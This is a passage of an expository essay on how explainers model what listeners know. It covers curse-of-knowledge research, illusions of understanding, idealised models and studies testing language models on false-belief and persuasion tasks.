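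A third person can sometimes notice the mistake. Suppose Tom, who has just found out about the hole, tells Bob about it and expects this to explain the floor. Mary knows that Bob helped to find the hole. In the notation used before,

B(Mary, B(Tom, Expl(Bob, hole, wet)) ∧ ¬Expl(Bob, hole, wet)).

She believes that Tom thinks his remark will work and that it won't, so she can step in and mention the rain.

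### How well people judge what others know

Mary's mistakes come from lapses of memory. Psychologists and economists have also found a more regular error: people who know something tend to overestimate how far others share their knowledge. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named it the curse of knowledge in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They asked one group to predict companies' earnings from information published beforehand. Another group saw the same information and the actual earnings, and had to estimate the first group's predictions. Their estimates leaned towards the actual earnings, which made them less accurate than if they had ignored those figures. The bias shrank by about half when they traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, and so could lose money by guessing wrong.

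This design is close to the explainer's situation. The informed group could see the uninformed group's evidence and had a reason to set their extra knowledge aside, but they still could not do so completely. However, they were estimating a group's average forecast rather than talking to anyone, so they could not ask questions.

In the most famous demonstration, from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation, some participants tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and others tried to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to get about half of them right, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. A tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps, and she finds it hard to imagine the taps without it. Much of the gap comes from the task, since a rhythm without a melody carries very little information and few people have practised communicating this way. Newton's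 figures come from an unpublished dissertation and are a poor guide to how often ordinary explanations fail.

Raymond Nickerson (1999) proposed a general account of how people judge what others know in *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know*. In his account, people start from a model of their own knowledge and take out what they recognise as unusual about themselves, which leaves a rough model of what anybody knows. They then change this to fit whatever they learn about the particular listener. Starting from oneself is often sensible, because people who live in the same place and speak the same language share most of what they know. But the adjustments tend to be too small, and specialists in particular may no longer notice which parts of their knowledge are special.

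The effect varies in strength. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about a girl whose violin someone moves to another container while she is out of the room. Adults who knew which container it was now in were less inclined to expect her to look in the original one, provided they could think of a reason why she might look in the new one. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment with many more participants in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014) and estimated a much smaller effect. Adults seem to handle a simple story like this fairly well, and the bias may matter more when the listener's ignorance is harder to keep in mind.

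Even tutors, who talk to one pupil at a time and can watch his reactions, can misjudge what he believes. Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong (2004), in *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?*, compared tutors' judgments with what their pupils understood about the circulation of the blood. The tutors could judge to some extent how much of the correct account a pupil had learned, but they were very poor at recognising the pupil's own mistaken account. This matters because false beliefs can stop a true statement from explaining anything. A tutor who knows which facts a pupil is missing, but not which false beliefs he holds, is in Mary's position when Bob thinks that the handyman has already mended the roof. She can correctly conclude that he hasn't heard about the rain and tell him about it, but he still won't understand.

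### Which beliefs people pick out

People mention only some of what another person believes. Someone who watches a friend empty a fruit basket in search of her keys will say that she thinks the keys might be in the basket, but won't mention her belief that she owns a basket. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) investigates how people choose which beliefs to mention.

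They showed 41 people short animations in which a player opened boxes to look for the coloured keys that would unlock its way to a treasure chest. The participants then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs according to which they would be most likely to use. The researchers scored the same statements for accuracy, which was the probability that the statement was true given the player's moves, and for informativity, which was how much it would tell someone who could see the map but had drawn no conclusions from those moves. They also scored each belief for its causal relevance to what the player had just done:

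[(1 − N) × Nec]ᵃ × [N × Suf]ᵇ.

Nec is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief, and Suf is the probability that it would have acted as it did with the belief. N is how likely the player was to hold the belief in the first place. The researchers fitted the weights a and b to the participants' rankings. If the player has just looked into box 2, found it empty and walked to box 1, it is certain to believe that box 2 is empty, so N is 1 and the whole score is 0. The belief that box 1 contains a blue key scores much higher because it is a reason to go there.

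Causal relevance predicted people's average rankings with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and all three together reached only 0.82. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could do little to distinguish them, and its low correlation doesn't mean that people are careless about the truth. The causal scores also correlated at 0.81 with the scores that combined accuracy and informativity, so the experiment can't cleanly separate these explanations of the rankings.

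If explainers build their models of listeners in the same way, they will notice the beliefs that account for what a listener does and miss those that have not yet affected his behaviour. Bob's belief that the handyman has already come would be easy to miss, because it doesn't affect what he does until somebody mentions the rain. This is a guess about explaining, because Ying and colleagues' participants described the player to an unspecified audience and did not explain anything to the player.

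### Language models answering questions about beliefs

Researchers have mostly tested theory of mind in language models with questions about stories. The standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is gone. The model has to work out where she will look for it.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute over the results. One group found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did as well as people on false-belief tasks, but the model's training data probably included the published tests. Another group found that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on newly written tests. It did about as well as six-year-old children on 40 new false-belief tasks.

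Tomer Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief from such stories. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She would normally expect chocolate, but Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed the changed version. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared when they spelled out what the change meant, for instance that she could see through the bag. So the model's mistake was partly about what a transparent bag lets someone see. A listener would still get a worse explanation, because an explainer needs to know what people can see to know what they believe.

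In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer "reasoning" models, which produce intermediate text before they answer. They wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, in case the models had been trained on his, and found that reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to changes in the wording and the story. They attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way.

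Even perfect scores on these tests would be limited evidence that a model can explain well. A model can answer correctly on many of the stories by following a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them". The person who wrote the question has also already decided which belief matters, but Mary has to notice that it matters whether Bob knows about the rain, find out whether he does, and adjust her explanation to fit.

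### Using beliefs to choose what to say

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested these further steps with a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader must get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. If the target learns the right two, it will switch to the persuader's favourite proposal, but if it learns all four, it will prefer a different one.

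The target in this study was a simple program that chose whichever proposal best fitted its assigned preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but never volunteered anything. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences in the "revealed" version of the game but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

The researchers had 124 people play about 200 games of each version. People won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but its success rate in the hidden games was 11 points below people's and not reliably better than the 10% that the researchers counted as chance. It could work out what to say when it could see what was in the target's mind, but it did badly when it had to find that out.

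The main reason was that o1-preview usually didn't ask about everything it needed to know. People did so in about 40% of games, and none of the five language models in the study did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People won none of the games after one message, 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about equally well whether they sent one message or eight.

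Moore and colleagues then tried variations of the hidden game, with only 20 games for each. o1-preview won 60% of the time when it saw an example of a successful game beforehand, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly on every turn between asking for information and giving it. The models without extra reasoning also asked more questions in these variations, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often than before because they couldn't use the answers to choose better facts.

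A sequel, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with a later OpenAI model, o3, and added human targets. In one experiment, the human targets played a role with assigned preferences. In another, they followed their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The success rates were as follows, with the results for people against the program taken from the earlier study:

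| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 had the same weakness as its predecessor. In the hidden games, it asked 4.7 questions on average, compared with people's 6.1, but it also disclosed 5.3 facts, compared with people's 2.5. Two were enough, and disclosing too many would lose the game. Against human targets, o3 was at least as persuasive as people, even though it asked almost no questions. It averaged 0.4 questions in the hidden games with role-playing targets and, oddly, 2.2 when it could already see the answers.

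To find out how o3 managed this, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden games with role-playing targets, o3's disclosures and the human persuaders' would each have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The human targets' choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been. They helped the persuaders in ways the program didn't, perhaps by mentioning their preferences without being asked or by going along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good. Sometimes the persuader's favourite proposal suited the target better than the target's own first choice did. In the last experiment, persuaders could also win by changing what the targets cared about.

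The samples are small, and the difference between o3 and people in the hidden games with human targets was not statistically significant. The 94% comes from 18 games. The researchers also discarded 182 of the 413 role-playing games because the target's first choice didn't match the assigned preferences, and 224 of 422 in the last experiment for a similar reason. But o3 persuaded human targets far more often than chance in both experiments, which is enough to show that a listener's agreement is poor evidence that the speaker understood what the listener knew or wanted.

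The failure against the program is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues think that o3 has learned associations between situations and behaviour but lacks a model of how beliefs and desires cause people to act. They acknowledge that o3 might instead have had trouble planning over several turns or keeping track of what it had learned. The game is also the opposite of explaining in one way, because a persuader wins by leaving the target ignorant of certain facts.

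### When the listener's mind is easier to predict

Later models have done better on tasks where nobody needs to ask anything. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could bring about beliefs by acting instead of talking. A model might have to make a character, Olivia, believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it might let her see the machine in the kitchen, send her away and then move it. Some tasks required beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. To compare bringing beliefs about with answering questions about them, the researchers also wrote a story for every task in which the same goal came about, and asked the models what each character ended up believing.

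GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 acting tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Producing false beliefs was harder than producing true ones for both people and models. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding by acting were about an eighth of its odds of answering all the questions correctly. For GPT-5, there was no significant difference between the two. A model that can say what someone believes may therefore be unable to use that knowledge, but the size of this gap varies between models.

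GPT-5's success and o3's failure may reflect differences between the tasks as well as between the models. The characters in Slater and colleagues' study believe whatever they last saw, so a model can use this rule to predict their beliefs from the beginning. In the hidden version of MindGames, the persuader starts without the facts it needs about the target and has to detect that they are missing.

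In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 251 people with several language models in two strategy games against computer opponents. GPT-5 did about as well as people in one game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it scored higher than people against every opponent. Its scores rose as the opponents reasoned more deeply about their rivals, while people's fell slightly.

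In the work-or-shirk game, the researchers also told three other models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. All three scored better, but DeepSeek's model predicted no better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance. Before being told to predict, DeepSeek's model had shirked in nearly every round, so it may have gained mainly by becoming less predictable. As with o3 and its human targets, better results here did not require a more accurate picture of the other player.

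These games show that answering questions about what someone has in mind, finding out what that is, and acting on it are different skills, and that one model can be much better at some of them than at others. But none of the games involves explaining anything, and all the models tested came out in 2025 or before, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 adapt an explanation to a person.

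### Asking and watching

An explainer who is unsure what a listener knows can ask him, and the scoring scheme of Chandra and colleagues gives a rough idea of when asking is worthwhile. Suppose again that Mary thinks Bob knows about either the hole or the rain, but has no idea which. With the earlier penalties for length and for telling him things he knows, her best remark mentions both and scores 0.60. If she asks him first and then tells him only the fact he is missing, she scores 0.90, minus a penalty for asking. Asking is worthwhile if that penalty is less than 0.30. Once she knows that he passed the note about the handyman without comment, she can score 0.70 just by saying "It rained", so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.20.

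This calculation assumes that Bob gives an accurate answer. He can tell Mary whether he thinks the roof is sound, but if she asks whether he understands how the water got in, he may sincerely say yes and be wrong, like the adults who feel sure they know how something works until they try to explain it. Mary also has to suspect a gap in his knowledge before she asks about it. If she is certain that Bob knows about the wet floor, she won't think to ask, so this remedy is least likely to help when she is most confident in her mistake.

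People in conversation work out much of what they both know without asking outright. According to Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, these methods work only partly between people and robots. People may also misjudge what a robot knows. In a survey experiment, 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick a robot named Pepper by moving a ball while the robot looked away. Of the 155, 19% explained the robot's next action by saying it believed the man was deceiving it, although robots of this kind arguably have no beliefs about other minds. Shvo and colleagues suggest that a listener could make up for a poor explanation by working out what the explainer must believe. But a listener who credits the robot with thoughts it doesn't have would also be working from a bad model.

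An explainer can also watch for signs of misunderstanding and revise her model when she sees them. This is most useful when she has said too little. If Mary tells Bob about the hole and he still looks puzzled, she can infer that he was missing something else. If she has said too much, he understands her and at most looks bored, and if she has said nothing, there is no reaction to watch. A listener who accepts an explanation without understanding it also gives no warning, which is one reason o3's success with its human targets doesn't prove that it had modelled them correctly. Shvo and colleagues mention a technique by which a planning program learns a simple model of its listener and uses it to decide what to tell them. If listeners claim to understand when they don't, a program that learns from their responses will learn the wrong model.

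### Explaining to every possible listener

When asking is impossible or impractical, the explainer can look for a statement that works whatever the listener believes. Let K be the set of epistemic states that Mary thinks Bob might have. She needs a statement α for which Expl(Bob, α, wet) holds in every state in K. If Bob may be unaware of one fact or the other, the rain or the hole, she can say "It rained, and there is a hole in the roof." Shvo and colleagues point to work by Sarath Sreedharan and others that applies this idea to model reconciliation when the planner is unsure of the listener's model.

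The drawback is that Mary now deliberately says more than Bob needs. Only half of her remark will be new to him, and the remark will probably get longer as she allows for more states. A patient listener might not mind, but others could miss the new part in a long explanation.

Adding facts to an explanation also does not always make it safer. One correction was enough to make sense of the Fetch robot's plan, but a second could make the plan look wrong again. The explainer therefore has to test the whole explanation against each state in K.

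Sometimes no remark will work whatever Bob thinks of Mary. He might take her word about the roof, or he might think she is covering for the handyman and dismiss anything she says about it. In the second case, telling him more about the hole won't help, and she would do better to take him upstairs and show him the ceiling.

A remark that passes is guaranteed to work only if Bob's actual epistemic state is in K, and Mary has to come up with the members of K herself. If she starts from what she knows and adjusts too little, as Nickerson's account predicts, the states she leaves out will tend to be those in which Bob lacks something so familiar to her that she doesn't think of it as knowledge. All the housemates in the story know that rain comes in through a hole. If one of them didn't, even Mary's most careful explanation would probably not mention the hole.

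## When the explainer is wrong about the thing explained

Suppose Mary makes no mistakes about Bob but wrongly believes it rained overnight. A pipe split above the kitchen ceiling at two in the morning, and Mary, half asleep, mistook the sound of running water for rain. At breakfast, with Tom still away on his business trip, she tells Bob that it rained. Bob remembers the hole, immediately concludes that rain came through it and wet the floor, and rings the handyman to ask him to hurry.

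Mary believes what she said, so her explanation is sincere. She also knew what would make sense to Bob as an explanation of the floor, so her beliefs about him are adequate. But the explanation is false, so the handyman will mend the roof and the pipe will keep leaking.

### A mistake that the formulas cannot express

Shvo and colleagues call an explanation subjectively truthful if it meets two conditions. For Mary, Bob and the wet floor, these are

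B(Mary, Expl(Bob, rain, wet)) ∧ B(Mary, rain).

She believes that the rain would explain the floor to Bob, and she believes that it rained. Both conditions hold on the dry night, as they did in the original story.

No other formula in their language would do better. In that language, only statements about beliefs have objective truth values, and those values depend only on the agents' epistemic states. Mary and Bob could be in the same epistemic states whether the water came from the sky or from the pipe, so every such statement that is true in one story is also true in the other.

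The account does allow for false beliefs, as long as they are beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Mary thinks that Tom believes the roof is sound, but he spotted the hole on his way in. Then B(Mary, B(Tom, ¬hole)) is true and B(Tom, ¬hole) is false, so Mary's belief is mistaken. If we add a plumber who has found the split pipe as another agent, the formulas can represent that he believes a pipe leaked and that Mary believes none did, but not which of them is right.

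As with Halpern and Pearl's definition, a truth requirement is easy to add. Let w be a complete description of what really happened that night, and require α to be true in w and to have caused the wet floor there. "It rained" then fails on the dry night. (Model reconciliation avoids the problem by assuming that the planner's model is the ground truth.)

But Mary can't consult w. She can only ask whether, as far as she believes, her explanation would work for Bob and is true:

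B(Mary, Expl(Bob, rain, wet) ∧ rain).

For anyone who can combine two beliefs, this condition is the same as the condition for sincerity. Only someone who knows about the pipe can tell a true explanation from a merely sincere one, and Mary doesn't know about it.

### What a satisfied listener is worth

A listener can be satisfied with an explanation that misinforms him. Suppose that over many explanations Mary has a 0.8 probability of being right about the cause and an independent 0.9 probability of being right about the listener. Suppose also that when she is right about the listener, he accepts a false cause as readily as a true one. On average, 20% of the explanations accepted in those cases will then give a false cause.

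| | Right about the listener | Wrong about the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the cause | 72%: he understands the real cause | 8%: he hears the real cause but is not satisfied |
| Wrong about the cause | 18%: he is satisfied with a false cause | 2%: he hears a false cause and is not satisfied |

Listeners are satisfied 90% of the time and correctly informed 72% of the time. Of the satisfied listeners, 80% (72/90) have heard the real cause, which is the same as Mary's overall rate of being right about causes. Their satisfaction is evidence that she judged them well, but not that her explanation was true. If she judged every listener perfectly, she would correctly inform more of them (80%), but the share who accept a false explanation would also rise, from 18% to 20%.

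Being right about the cause and judging the listener correctly may not be independent. People who know a subject well tend to overestimate what others know about it, while someone who shares a listener's ignorance can easily guess what will make sense to him. Suppose Mary judges listeners correctly 87.5% of the time when she is right about the cause and every time when she is wrong. If she is right about the cause 80% of the time, she still satisfies 90% of her listeners, but only 70% are both satisfied and told the real cause. Only 78% of satisfied listeners have heard the real cause, compared with 80% of all listeners, so a listener's satisfaction is slight evidence that she was wrong.

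### The argument from the explainer's limits

Mary's mistake is an instance of a more general argument:

1. Explainers can offer only what their own mental models contain.
2. A mental model can be false without its holder noticing.
3. Listeners judge an explanation by how well it fits what they already believe.
4. So an explainer can give a false explanation, and a listener can accept it, without either of them detecting the error.

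The breakfast conversation shows that this can happen. How often it happens, and what might prevent it, depend on how far the three premises hold, and all three are too strong as stated.

### Passing on what one does not believe

In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a primary school teacher who believes that evolutionary theory is false. Stella admits that this belief rests on religious faith and that the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks that a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she reads reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her, and Lackey argues that they come to know this from her even though she doesn't know it herself, since she doesn't believe it.

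Stella's lesson is the reverse of Mary's remark to Bob. It is insincere under Shvo and colleagues' definition, but what she tells the children is accurate. An explanation can be more accurate than the explainer's beliefs, and Stella's was more accurate because she based it on the evidence.

One reply to Lackey is that the children really learn from the biologists who wrote Stella's books, and that the biologists believed what they wrote. Even if this is right, a person can still pass on a true explanation she rejects. A more limited objection is that Stella's mental model contains evolutionary theory. She understands it well enough to teach it and answer questions, but doesn't think it is true. So her example shows only that people can explain a theory they understand but don't believe.

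People can also pass on information they don't understand. The plumber might leave a note saying that a compression fitting on the riser has failed, and Mary might read it aloud to Bob without knowing what a compression fitting or a riser is. If Bob once worked for a builder, he will understand why the floor is wet, even though Mary won't, and he will know which tap to turn off. Some people would still hesitate to say that Mary had explained anything, as the participants did in Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's experiment when the vice-president didn't understand his own words.

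An explainer can also show the listener something. Shvo and colleagues note that people can explain by demonstrating or visualising as well as by telling, for example with a gesture or a highlighted region of a medical image. If Mary takes Bob upstairs to show him where she thinks the rain came in, he may notice that the damp patch follows the line of a pipe and that the boards under the hole are dry. Mary has then shown him the real cause while believing in another. This depends on luck, since she chooses what to point at based on her beliefs, and she might just point at the roof from the kitchen.

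People more often get around the limits of their own knowledge by relying on others. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people understand how the world works in far less detail than they think, and that they compensate by judging who knows what and depending on those people. Mary doesn't need to know anything about plumbing if she knows when to call a plumber. On the dry night she doesn't call one, because in her model the pipes have nothing to do with it.

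### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge how much they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this error the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method, in which they first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next, they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

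People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. They had overestimated it more for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that this was more than general overconfidence.

Other researchers have repeated the finding with different people and topics. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested 48 children in each of three school grades. The second and fourth graders overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, found the illusion for both devices and mental disorders. It was smaller for the disorders, which participants thought society understood less well.

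In a second experiment, Zeveney and Marsh asked 50 people to explain eight mental disorders and another 50 to list as many characteristics of each as they could. The explainers' average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31, while the describers' barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. The published F value of 4.12 would not give the reported p value of 0.002, so one of the statistics must be a misprint, though the reported effect size agrees with the p value. The results suggest that trying to explain something reveals gaps that thinking about it does not.

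*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) makes that reading harder to maintain. In its three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants, people explained one item and then re-rated their understanding of everything on their list. Their ratings fell for the other items too. After explaining a zip, for instance, they also claimed to know less about how snow forms, although writing about zips could not have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow. In the last two experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead. Their ratings also fell, in one experiment by about half as much as the explainers' did. In that experiment, the additional drop for the item people had explained was only barely significant (p = 0.046, which corresponds to a one-sided test).

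Meyers and colleagues consider several possible reasons for this. Failing to explain one thing may make people doubt the rest of what they know, or the illusion may be a form of general overconfidence after all. Part of the drop may also come from repeating the question, which may make people suspect that their first answer was too high. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson also found that ratings fell for devices people had not explained, and that part of the drop remained a week later.

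Wilson mentions regression to the mean as another possibility. People who happen to rate themselves unusually high or low the first time tend to give a more average rating the next time. But this would raise the low ratings as well as lower the high ones, so it would explain little of the drop in the whole group's average unless the researchers had picked out items with unusually high ratings.

A better objection is that the two ratings may measure different things. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) suggests that ratings may drop because people first rate their knowledge of what a device does and later their knowledge of its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions and has no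 interest in radio waves. But Meyers and colleagues told participants in their later experiments to consider whether they could explain the causal chain, and the ratings still fell, so this difference probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

Relying on experts lets people manage with shallow knowledge, but it may also keep them from noticing how shallow that knowledge is. Wilson describes research in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI system could quickly tell them, and that this will increase as answers become easier to get.

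This research is of limited help with Mary's case, mainly because it concerns missing knowledge. A person explaining a zip discovers a gap when she gets to the slider and has nothing to write, but a false model may have no gap. Mary could fill a page with how rain gets through a hole, runs along a joist and drips on to the kitchen floor, and she would probably finish it more confident than before. The people who used their thermostats like accelerators also had an account of how their heating worked. Explaining can expose a false belief if it clashes with something else the explainer knows. For example, many adults who rarely cycle draw a bicycle's chain round both wheels, and they might see the mistake if they had to explain how such a bicycle could turn a corner. Mary is unlikely to discover her mistake this way, because nothing she knows about houses rules out rain as the cause.

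### Testing the model by prediction

A person is less likely to hold a false model without noticing when she uses it to predict things she doesn't yet know. Heck (2026) applies this idea to scientists in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) had suggested that scientists might suffer from the same illusion as everyone else. Heck accepts that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends trying to falsify them. He thinks preregistration (recording hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data) and formal models are well suited to uncovering illusions of understanding.

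His definition of a cause, which comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, shows why the puddle doesn't test Mary's model. A cause is typically one of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the effect. It isn't enough by itself, and the others aren't enough without it, but a different set could have produced the same effect. In the original story, the hole is a cause because rain and a hole together wet the floor and rain alone would not have. But a leaking pipe would also have wetted it. Both models predict a wet floor, so seeing the puddle doesn't help Mary choose between them.

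The next dry night does. Suppose she is 95% sure that it rained and gives a leak the other 5%. She mops the floor, goes to bed under a clear sky, and finds another puddle in the morning. If the pipes are sound, the chance of a new puddle is perhaps 2%, since somebody might have spilled something. If a pipe is leaking, it is perhaps 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leak is now

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70.

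A second wet morning after a second dry night would raise it to about 99%.

This only works if Mary has considered a leak. If she gives it a probability of zero, no number of puddles will change her mind, and she may start to blame Bob for them. She also needs a case where the rival models make different predictions. Anyone who turns a thermostat up to its maximum on a cold evening will eventually get a warm room, just as the accelerator theory predicts. To discover that the theory is wrong, they would have to time how long the room takes to reach 20 degrees at two different settings, and few people have any reason to do this. Prediction is also less useful for events that will not happen again. If the pipe had frozen, split and then frozen shut, Mary might never have seen a second puddle.

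### What listeners check

Bob could catch the mistake himself, depending on what he compares the explanation with, but his own beliefs may favour the wrong answer. Shvo and colleagues suggest that the most plausible explanations are those that require the least change in what the listener believes. They note that Bob would sooner accept rain than a story in which Alan Turing dropped in during the night and spilled some water. On the dry night, Bob already believes there is a hole, so to accept the rain he only has to give up his belief about the weather, whereas to accept the leak he has to believe that a second thing has gone wrong with the house in the same week. A plumber who correctly told him about the leak would therefore have more trouble convincing him than Mary did.

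In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) tested how satisfied listeners are with a false explanation that fits their experience. They made two videos about force, each just over two minutes long, with the same pictures, the same speaker and similar language. One gave the correct explanation, that a force makes an object accelerate and that a golf ball stops because of friction. The other presented two common misconceptions, that a moving object needs a force to keep it going and that it carries a store of force, so the golf ball stops when its force runs out.

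At a German university, 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom had dropped physics years earlier, watched the videos. They rated whether the video was correct and clear, whether they understood force, and whether they needed to learn more about it. They also answered multiple-choice questions whose options included correct answers and answers that fitted the misconceptions.

| | False video (69 people) | Correct video (80 people) |
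|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had understood, from 1 (strongest) to 5 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct answers, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| Misconceived answers, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.35 |

Both groups thought they had understood, but only the group that watched the correct video had. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to seem more convincing than the correct one, because it matches everyday experience, but they found no significant difference. The result is very close to the assumption behind the 90% and 72% figures, that people accept a false cause as readily as a true one. It is also consistent with the popularity of physics videos that have the same fault. A video on a German YouTube channel that implies a car "has" force had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes in June 2021.

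The participants knew little physics, though, and may have assumed that anything in a university study would be correct. Someone who remembered Newton's laws would have noticed the mistake. The golf ball example could not have shown them the mistake, because the ball stops under both the mistaken explanation and Newton's laws. A space probe that coasts for years with its engine off would have been a better example.

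In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Fabrice Clément and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, since communication would hardly benefit them if they believed everything they heard. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether what she says is consistent with what they know. The paper discusses experiments in which even children of three or four prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

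So listeners do not judge only by fit, but judging the speaker would not have helped Bob. Mary is honest, means well, and is usually right about the house. Vigilance about speakers works best against people who lie or are often careless. To catch a competent person's honest mistake, Bob has to rely on what he knows himself. If he took the rubbish out at three in the morning and saw the stars, he will object. He could also ask Mary how she knows. She would say that she heard it, which sounds like a good reason, but one look at the dry garden path would show that she was wrong.

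Suppose the listeners in the earlier calculation reject half of the false explanations they would otherwise have accepted. The share who accept a false cause falls from 18% to 9%, so 72/81, or 89%, of the satisfied listeners have heard the real cause. Their satisfaction is now some evidence that Mary was right, and this evidence is stronger when they know more things that Mary doesn't.

### Whether understanding requires truth

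The false explanations discussed so far have been failures, but physicists and economists often explain things with models they know to be false, and many philosophers think these models give real understanding. The ideal gas is a standard example. At a constant temperature, halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure, which is known as Boyle's law. To explain this, a teacher may ask her class to imagine particles that have no size, never collide with one another and bounce off the walls of a box.

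Consider a particle of mass m moving at speed v between two opposite walls a distance L apart. It strikes one of these walls every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. For N particles, dividing the total force by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of

p = Nm⟨v²⟩ / V,

where V = L³ is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the particles. The temperature fixes ⟨v²⟩, so p × V stays the same when the volume changes. In a smaller box, the particles hit the walls more often and each wall has less area.

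Real molecules have a size, and in ordinary air each one collides with others several billion times a second. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls idealisations that ignore these facts felicitous falsehoods. She thinks a falsehood can be central to someone's understanding if it brings out features that matter for the purpose at hand and its difference from the truth is negligible for that purpose. In an earlier paper, she gives the example of a child who learns that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child understands more about human origins than one who has never heard of evolution.

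Angela Potochnik similarly concludes in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that science aims at understanding more than at truth, and that the two can conflict. The world is causally complicated and human minds are limited, so scientists use false assumptions to make particular causal patterns stand out. Which pattern is worth picking out depends on what they want to know.

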